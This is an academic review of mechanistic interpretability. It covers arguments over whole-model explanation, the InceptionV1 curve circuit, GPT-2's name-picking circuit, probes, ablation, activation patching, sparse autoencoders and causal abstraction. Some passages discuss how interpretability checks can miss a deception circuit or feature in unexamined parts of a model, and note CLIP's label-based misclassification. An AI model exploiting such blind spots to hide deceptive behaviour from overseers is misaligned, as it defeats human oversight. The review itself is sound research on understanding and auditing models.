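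### The argument for studying whole models

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that XAI needs research of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Most XAI research develops separate methods and matches each one to a particular context.
2. These methods do not show how a trained model works as a whole, even if we apply several of them.
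3. When the stakes are high, safety requires knowing how the model works as a whole.
4. Coordinated research like that of the life sciences can supply this knowledge.

They conclude that researchers should look for the mechanisms of trained models, at least where the stakes justify the effort. They would keep other methods, which take less work and are often good enough for a narrow question.

Kästner and Crook support the claim about separate methods by comparing XAI methods to scientific instruments. An EEG measures the brain's electrical activity but doesn't show the brain's structure. In the same way, neither LIME nor a counterfactual explanation shows how the model gets from input to output, and combining their results doesn't give a general picture either. On safety, they argue that nobody can test a model on every possible input, so it may fail on one that nobody tried. They also cite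 the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations well enough to notice anomalies and intervene.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. A heat map could have highlighted the label, but it would not have shown why the model relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers examining CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text. This finding explains the mistake and leads us to expect similar ones with other objects and labels. Kästner and Crook ask what could happen if an airport weapons scanner had the same weakness.

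The CLIP case is good evidence that internal components can explain an error that other methods only locate. It is weaker evidence that safety requires knowledge of the whole model, because knowing about one type of neuron was enough. Someone could also have learned to predict the error without looking inside the model, by trying many labels on many objects, although knowing about the neurons gives a reason to try labels in the first place. Kästner and Crook themselves accept that a fairly abstract or partial description is sometimes enough.

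### Taking an image classifier apart

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes three steps in the search for a mechanism. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler tasks. Localisation finds the components that perform each task. Recomposition, which is optional, rebuilds the mechanism from what the researchers have learned. Like Kästner and Crook, he illustrates this with a study in which Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues investigated how InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, detects curves.

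They began by generating an artificial picture for each neuron in the first five layers, designed to make that neuron as active as possible. They used the pictures to sort the neurons into families that respond to colour contrasts, lines, curves and so on. This gave them a list of simpler tasks that might contribute to detecting a curve.

To find out which neurons did contribute, they traced the connections backwards from the curve neurons to the input. Each connection has a weight, a parameter that determines how strongly one neuron affects the next. From the weights, they found that the earliest neurons in the chain respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into rough line segments, then into lines and simple curves, and the curve neurons combine those. Researchers call such a group of connected neurons a circuit. This one has about 50,000 parameters, but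 a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

Artificial pictures can mislead, so the researchers also checked how the curve neurons responded to natural images. The results did not rule out that the neurons were detecting a few particular curved objects, so the researchers drew curves with various colours and fills. The neurons responded to all of them.

Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand, following their own description of the circuit. It responded to test images much as the trained network did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false description would probably have failed. But two networks can respond alike and still compute their responses differently. So the reconstruction shows that building curves from lines is enough to produce the behaviour, while the evidence that InceptionV1 itself works this way comes from its weights.

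### Conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the model computes at each layer. Suppose a model multiplies 4 by 3 by adding three fours. If we explain its answer as a lookup in a stored table, our explanation gives the correct output, 12, but its steps don't match the model's.

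They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- The explanation is model-level. It concerns the network itself, and not the larger product, which may also include search tools, hidden instructions or other models.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict outputs doesn't qualify.
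- It is causal-mechanistic. It follows the process step by step from cause to effect and leaves no gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

The requirement that a mechanistic explanation have no gaps is very hard to meet. The curve study follows the process from the input to the curve neurons, so it can explain how InceptionV1 detects curves, but not how the network gets from curves to the label "car". The discovery about CLIP's neurons is useful, but it leaves out most of the steps between the written word and the output.

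Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against assuming that every network has one correct division into parts. In the brain, a neuron's firing is an activity within a larger mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell open and close. Neither level is more real, and which one we should describe depends on what we want to predict or control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right level of precision depends on our purposes. This is consistent with their ontic condition, since descriptions at several levels can all refer to things that exist. But researchers then need a way to check whether a simple description matches the detailed network, which theories of causal abstraction aim to provide.

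Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if networks make little use of "alien concepts", which people could never understand however well someone explained them. They call the belief that such concepts play only a small part "explanatory optimism", and they present it as a conjecture without arguing for it. Kästner and Crook are more confident because scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things. For instance, the curve researchers borrowed the idea of a recurring "motif" from biologists who study networks in cells. That is a reason to try, but success with curves tells us little about concepts that have no familiar counterpart.

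### Whether the idea transfers from biology

Páez thinks it's a mistake to apply theories of natural mechanisms to deep neural networks. As he reads Machamer, Darden and Craver, we identify a mechanism's entities and activities by their physical properties, including where and when they occur, and the activities must involve real causes. The nodes of a neural network exchange numbers, and calling these numbers "signals" draws an analogy with biological neurons but doesn't truly describe a causal process. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but Páez argues that nobody could match these to the network's mathematical operations, and that each run may use different physical components. He also rejects explanations that describe functions, such as detecting curves, because on this theory a function is a role in a mechanism, and he thinks there is no mechanism here.

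Rabiza concedes that descriptions of neural networks are not complete mechanistic explanations, since they omit the hardware. He treats them as mechanism sketches, which deliberately leave out some of the structure. Many kinds of machine can do the same computation as long as their parts reliably distinguish the relevant values. We therefore need to mention the hardware only when it affects the result, for example when the processor in a self-driving car is too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

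This reply works for actual runs of a model, which even Buijsman accepts are causal processes. Páez has a stronger case about the abstract function, but the weights and the hand-built network would still be evidence about how it works.

Páez also claims that nobody can give a true description of a network's hidden layers, because many settings of the parameters would perform equally well and we can't verify which one produced the output. This confuses whether the training data determine the parameters with whether anyone can find out what they are. The data don't determine them, but the developers can read them from a file. Páez's claim is correct about outsiders, such as a loan applicant who can only submit forms to a bank's model and can't tell which of many possible internal arrangements produced her refusal.

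### How much researchers have explained

The effect of changing one value in a network depends on many other values, so Rabiza worries that large networks may resemble systems that nobody can usefully divide into parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one function may involve many neurons.

Kästner and Crook reply that the parts don't have to be neurons. How far we can divide a network is a matter of degree, and only research can settle it. Rabiza describes a promising case. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model as combinations of more than 4,000 patterns, or "features". Different features responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human judge found the features much easier to interpret than the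 neurons.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a model may not use a feature that is easy to interpret. A sparse autoencoder may also reproduce the neurons' activity through a different computation from the model's. Researchers therefore have to alter a feature inside the model and check whether the output changes.

Scale is another difficulty. The curve study covered ten neurons and the layers leading up to them, in a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters. The Anthropic study used a language model with one layer, whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur. For example, many of the curve neurons differ only in the angle they respond to. Kästner and Crook also expect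 automation to help and some findings to carry over from one model to another. By mid-2024 researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. But Barez and colleagues report that training one type of circuit-tracing tool for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that such training remains impractical for the largest models.

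Kästner and Crook suggest that slow research could even be a benefit. If companies had to explain their models before using them in high-stakes settings, governments and the public would have more time to respond. However, a waiting period would provide the same delay without requiring any explanation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another review, concludes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. One of the best-understood cases is how a language model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy "Mary" to the output.

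Several explanations can fit all the evidence available at a given time, and even careful explanations of small networks have needed revision. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as the rotations of a square. One team published an explanation of the networks' method in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third found gaps in both and offered a broader account.

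Barez and colleagues think that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and that nobody knows how much a readable description leaves out. This is a problem for Kästner and Crook's argument, because they think safety requires knowledge of whole models, and nobody yet has that knowledge for large ones. Partial knowledge can reveal a particular danger, as it did with CLIP, but it can't show that a model is free of dangers. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deceiving people, although one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly which components they examined and also test how the model behaves.

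## Experiments on a model's internal components

Researchers test a proposed mechanism by reading a network's internal values, called activations, or by changing them during a run and observing the effect on the output. The main techniques are probes, ablation, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Each supports a different claim, and researchers often claim more than the technique they used can support.

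### The name-picking circuit

In the best-known test case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Researchers still try out methods on the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single word, which is easy to score.

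GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers for each word it has read and updates these lists in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words' lists to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes one word's list at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the final word's list to compute a score for every possible next word. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name scored 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

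They traced most of this lead to 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" is repeated and record where the name first occurred. Others carry that record to the end of the sentence, where it steers the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer, away from John and towards Mary.

If this is right, repeating both names should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it did so in 0.4% of cases. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

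### Probes

A probe is a small separate model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, they could record the activations at the final word of thousands of sentences and train a probe to predict whether the right name came first or second. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can use.

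A network may make no use of a property that a probe can read from its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite two findings about probes. In 2019 researchers showed that probes could learn even randomly assigned labels, so a high score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise. In 2021 others deleted properties from a language model's activations and found that how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it.

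### Ablation and backup components

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value, while the rest of the network runs as usual. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists three common replacements: zero, the component's average over a set of inputs, and its value on a different input.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual average. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop; Anna gave a drink to". This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice. If the model then favors the correct name by less, the head matters to the task, at least for these sentences and this replacement.

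A component's average output may be a value that the network never produces. If a component outputs 1 when the right name comes first and −1 when it comes second, and both happen equally often, its average is 0, which later components may never have received. The result then partly reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar values, just as a model's response to an unrealistic loan form can reflect an accident of training.

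Ablation can also miss components that matter. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name. They identified eight of these backup heads, only four of which had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The name movers do supply the answer in a normal run, so a small drop after ablation doesn't show that the model makes no use of a component.

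Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole in several ways. When they ablated every head outside it, the right name kept 87% of its lead. But a smaller circuit, without the backups and some heads that work against the right answer, came within 3% of the full model, so more than one circuit can score well on this test.

In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 points apart, almost as much as the original lead, so the circuit must leave out something that the model can use.

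### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's value in one run with its value from another, which can show that this value carries the difference between the two runs. For example, the sentence about Mary and John can be paired with a version that begins "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but her name comes first in the original and second in the new version. If GPT-2 uses position to direct the name movers, copying the position signal from the second run into the first should direct them to the wrong name.

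Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) ran this experiment in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* When they patched all 768 of the final word's numbers three-quarters of the way through the network, the model answered "John" in 55% of cases. When they patched only a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of those numbers, the share rose to 75%. This is good evidence that the direction carries the position signal, but a successful patch alone doesn't rule out that other components carry the same information.

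Wang and colleagues used a narrower version called path patching, which changes what a component sends to one destination and leaves its other connections unchanged. They worked backwards through the circuit, first looking for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those.

### Patching through an idle path

Researchers patch directions because networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons. They can search automatically for the direction whose patch best produces the intended change in output, but Makelov and colleagues showed that this search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

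Their simplest example is a network with one input, three hidden units and one output:

- The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output.
- The second unit is always 0, but the output would add twice its value if it were anything else.
- The third unit copies the input and passes it to the output.

For an input of 1, the units are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. If we patch in the sum of the first two units from a run with an input of 5, their sum becomes 5 but their difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. The patch produces this output by using variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is idle in every normal run. The result therefore doesn't show that the network stores its input in the first two units.

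The same thing happened in GPT-2. The search found a direction in a block of neurons that Wang and colleagues had not considered significant. Patching this direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Patching the whole block slightly increased the lead. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. By contrast, the direction that carried the position signal in the final word's list worked almost as well without its disconnected part.

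Developers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues think idle paths also explain why this works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that have no effect on the output, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part, and removing that part may weaken a good patch. For example, they calculate that a patch on the third unit of the small network keeps only 20% of its effect once they remove the disconnected part.

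That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the standard length of 1. At the standard length, both the patch and the misleading patch keep their full effect, because removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same combination, twice the second unit plus the third, which is the output. The small network therefore can't show whether the removal test works.

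Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since a few such components could change it together. In their own experiments on facts, the patches often changed the answer, and the effect vanished without the disconnected part.

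Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction, but the result for the whole block is harder to answer. If the block normally carried the position signal, replacing all its values should have moved the model towards "John". The block might carry the signal in two forms that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in so many places. A patch shows what a network can do with a value, but researchers also need to check whether the network produces such values in ordinary runs.

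### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches test for something the researcher already has in mind, such as the position of a name. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of features from the activations. Given a list of activations x, it computes a longer list h and then tries to rebuild x from it:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity small:

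‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the entries of h multiplied by a chosen number λ, pushes most entries to 0. Each entry of h is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that make it large.

If a sparse autoencoder succeeds, a few features at a time are enough to rebuild the activations approximately. This doesn't show that the features are the network's own units, because other sets of features might do equally well. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. According to Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the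 smaller one, although both had trained on the same data. The smaller set was therefore incomplete. Leask and colleagues also found that many features of a larger autoencoder break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so those features are not basic units either.

Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders may be useful, and suggest choosing a size that suits the task. But if a developer finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder, the network may still represent deception. Cirillo and colleagues warn that the learned features may not include the concept a researcher wants to suppress.

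### Claims that outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort these techniques by Pearl's three kinds of question, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals. Probes and sparse autoencoders show correlations, while ablation and patching show what happens when a researcher changes part of the model. Joshi and colleagues argue that papers often claim more than their methods can show. For example, researchers who patch a few attention heads may call them "the circuit" for a task, which suggests that no other part of the model could perform it.

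They measured the problem by collecting 186 claims from 50 papers and having a language model compare each claim's wording with the method behind it. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method supports. Other language models repeated the ratings, with moderate agreement.

The figure drops to 47% if conventional expressions such as "the circuit" don't count against a claim. The raters treated "encodes" as a claim about what would have happened in a particular case, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can extract the information. They also ignored hedges such as "may". Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

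### Rerunning a single case

Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about single cases are largely unverifiable, such as the claim that GPT-2 would have answered "John" to a particular sentence if a certain attention head had produced a different value. Pearl's method for such questions first infers the background factors behind the case, and Joshi and colleagues object that patching has no model of those factors.

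Researchers can test what a trained network would have output for a particular sentence if an attention head's value had been different. They rerun the sentence with that value changed and look at the new output. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network contains no randomness of its own, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same result. The input is the only background factor, and the researchers know it. An experimenter who assigns people to postcodes can't run the same test, because nobody can live through the same year in two places. If a model picks its words partly by chance, researchers can compare the words' scores or reuse the same random numbers in both runs.

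Patching always gives the same answer as a true counterfactual when the counterfactual is a specified change to an activation in a recorded run, although Joshi and colleagues list the question of when the two agree as open.

Their doubts are more convincing when a question doesn't specify exact activations. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone establishes which activations amount to recognising harm and what values they would have had. "If this head had been missing" is also ambiguous, because replacing the head's output with zero, an average or its value from another sentence may lead to different model outputs. Rerunning the model on one sentence provides little evidence about other sentences, and a loan applicant who sees only the bank's decision can't rerun the model at all.

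A correct counterfactual can also fail to identify the cause. The name movers produced GPT-2's answer, "Mary", but the model would usually have given the same answer without them.

### Unstated assumptions

Researchers need identification assumptions to get from an experiment to a claim about a mechanism. Lin and Liu list three for patching: the chosen components include every route by which the relevant information travels, the patch doesn't activate an idle path, and the measured score reflects the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they examined on neural networks' internal workings had a section stating its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None of the papers in a second sample of thirty had such a section either.

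These counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu selected the papers in both samples instead of drawing them at random. One person coded the first ten papers. Two people coded the other thirty from abstracts and metadata, which would not normally show a section of the main text.

A paper can also test an assumption without devoting a section to it. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model to test whether the circuit included every route, and they reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

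Lin and Liu's main point, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that a circuit can score well without being the mechanism the model uses. They judge that eight of the ten papers relied at least partly on such scores to support causal claims. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions were false. If Wang and colleagues had done this, reviewers might have asked about idle paths a year before Makelov and colleagues described them.

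### Certified interventional fidelity

Even the score may be less certain than it looks, because researchers usually report an average over a limited number of runs. They may also check the average as they go and stop when it looks good, so a good result can be due to chance. Asiaee proposes certified interventional fidelity to prevent this. Researchers first declare which inputs and interventions their claim covers, and define a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The method then calculates bounds that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, contain the true average at every point in the experiment, no matter how often researchers check the results or when they stop.

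This protection makes the estimate less precise. If researchers fix the number of runs n in advance and accept a probability δ of being wrong, a standard formula puts the true average within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the measured one. For 2,000 runs and a 5% chance of error, that margin is about 0.03. If they may stop at any time, the same approach gives a margin of 0.07. Asiaee also uses a method that gives a smaller margin when scores vary little, and on the name-picking task it narrowed the margin to about 0.005. Researchers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the mix they declared. If they test many circuits and report the best, they need a further correction.

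For the name-picking task, Asiaee copied a circuit's activations from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97% on average, and 357 runs were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 95%. The three name-mover heads alone restored 96%, probably because they perform the last step, so restoring their output restores the answer whatever went wrong earlier. A circuit can therefore have a high certified score even if it leaves out most of the mechanism.

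The certificate also applies only to the declared interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits. It agreed with the original 99% of the time when the test replaced about a tenth of its internal values with those from another image, but only 69% of the time when the test replaced half.

Asiaee says that the method makes an estimate reliable but doesn't establish that the estimated quantity reveals the mechanism. A patch that works through an idle path has a real average effect on the output, so the method could certify that effect too.

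## When a simpler description keeps a network's causal structure

A circuit can restore most of a model's answer and still leave out most of the mechanism. To test a proposed mechanism more strictly, researchers need to know what it predicts for each change they make inside the network. The theory of causal abstraction provides these predictions by treating the network as one causal model and the researchers' simple description as another. Researchers can then check whether the two respond alike to matching interventions.

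### The condition

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define what it takes for a system to carry out a particular computation. Their central condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

- L is the detailed system, such as a neural network, and H is the simple model.
- i is an intervention on L, and Lᵢ is the network after that intervention.
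- Run gives the values of all of a model's variables once it has run.
- τ translates the network's values into values of the simple model's variables.
- ω translates the intervention i into the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we make the corresponding change to the simple model and run that. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if both sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers. Without an intervention, the condition requires only that the simple model describe ordinary runs correctly. We use interventions to test whether it also describes the steps between input and output.

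### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with a small network that receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. It determines whether the first two inputs and the last two are either both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. The simple model does this in three steps. It tests whether the first two inputs are the same, tests whether the last two are the same, and outputs "agree" if both tests gave the same result and "disagree" otherwise.

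The network has two hidden layers of four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

To translate, we read the first test as "same" if h₁ equals h₂ and "different" otherwise, and we read the second test likewise from h₃ and h₄. An output of 0 means "agree" and a positive output means "disagree". The k values have no counterpart in the simple model.

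For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the h values are (1, 0, 0, 0), the k values are (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. This means "disagree", which is correct because only the first pair differs. Now we run the network again, but replace h₃ and h₄ with the values they take for the input (0, 0, 1, 0), which are 1 and 0. The h values become (1, 0, 1, 0), the k values become (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is 0, or "agree". The corresponding change to the simple model sets its second test to "different". Its first test is already "different", so the simple model also outputs "agree".

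The match depends on which interventions we allow. Suppose we set h₁ to 1,000, h₃ to 1, and h₂ and h₄ to 0. These values translate to "different" for both tests, so the simple model outputs "agree". The network outputs 999 − 0.99 × 1,001 = 8.01, which means "disagree". Inputs of 0 and 1 never produce an h value of 1,000, and for this kind of abstraction Geiger and colleagues consider only values that inputs can produce.

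### Variables spread over many neurons

In a trained network, a step of the simple model may not correspond to any group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network that had learned a harder version of the task with two pairs. The researchers found no match between groups of neurons and the two tests until they rotated the space of a layer's values. A rotation replaces the neurons' values with weighted combinations of them and loses no information. For two neurons with values a and b, the new variables might be 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.6b − 0.8a. Researchers can patch one new variable, convert the result back into neuron values and let the network continue.

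A computer usually searches for the rotation that makes the patched network's output match the simple model's most often. The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested input pairs for which the patched network gives the output the simple model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this method to study how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, which repeat in a fixed order.

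A perfect score does not establish causal abstraction. *PLOT* (2026) points out that it supports the match only for the pairs tested. The score also compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that this leaves out the simple model's variables and the connections between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even exact agreement under all interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. To show this, researchers also have to assign separate parts of the network to separate variables, as in the example with two pairs.

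### How any algorithm can fit

Rotation is only one kind of translation, and the definition of causal abstraction allows others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible translation of a layer's values, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

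- We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the values leads to that output.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
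- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and we want to place one step of the algorithm there. The proof uses a translation that turns the layer's values for each input into something like a pair of that input's number, such as (5, 5) for input 5 and (9, 9) for input 9. The first number stands for the algorithm's step, and it determines that step's value because it identifies the input. If we patch the step from input 9 into a run on input 5, we get (9, 5). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which neuron values it turns back into, and we choose values that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such values exist.

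In patched runs, then, the translation carries out the algorithm's computation. The network only needs to preserve the input and be able to produce every output.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that can be translated into the simple model with two tests, but only in a strange way. One component tests whether the first pair of inputs match, but no other component uses the result. Another works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. To translate the circuit, we treat the unused result as the first test and infer the second test's result by comparing the unused result with the final answer. But to set the first test to "same", we would have to replace the component that works out the answer with one that uses only the second pair, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to changing a value in it.

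The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made a similar objection to loose definitions of computation, arguing that they count almost any physical object as carrying out almost any computation. Many philosophers thought that a definition requiring the right causal structure would avoid the problem. Geiger and colleagues accept that Sutter and colleagues' theorem extends the problem to causal definitions, including their own if it places no limit on translations. Woodward's conditions for an intervention don't supply that limit, because they apply only after we have chosen the variables.

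### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible neural networks to act as translations. They first used a version of the task with two pairs in which each input was a list of four numbers. When rotations were used as translations, a network that had learned the task matched the algorithm with two tests much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones. With the more powerful reversible networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random parameters, the score was over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

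They repeated the experiment with the name-picking task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm for this task checks which of two names the sentence repeats, then outputs the other. The powerful translations matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The largest model began to pick the right name only after about 3,000 steps of training, so the ability to choose the right name in the untrained models must have come from the translation.

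The most direct evidence comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use known algorithms. Each network had to test whether each of three pairs matched, then compute a logical function of the results a, b and c. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c", and outputs "true" if either holds. A second computes b and "a or c", and outputs "true" if both hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer. When the researchers trained a network to use the first, rotations matched the network to that algorithm perfectly, but to the second only about 75% of the time. With the powerful translations, the difference almost vanished. The same happened when they trained a network to use the second algorithm.

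One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first input and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed near 50% with every translation Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that their translation networks were too small to find the match.

### Many explanations of one small network

Problems can also arise without elaborate translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations and test each one.

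They first looked for circuits and found 85, each a part of the network that computed the function perfectly on its own. On average, they could label the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from candidate algorithms. An algorithm for "exclusive or" might check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it might check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

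As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

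Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second criterion is too strict, because a network can store an intermediate result in two places, much as GPT-2 has backup heads for copying names, and then both locations are correct. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they give different accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

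Méloux and colleagues think it reasonable for researchers who only want to predict or control a network to accept several explanations of it, provided they state that goal. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will help researchers who want to know how the network works. In their experiments, simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one, and they see no good reason to reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than its rival.

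### Allowing only linear translations

Researchers can avoid the triviality theorem by allowing only rotations and other linear translations, which is already common practice. These plausibly find what the network uses, because each layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values, so later layers can easily read information that lies along a single direction. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear score for the largest Pythia model also rose during training, roughly as the model learned the task.

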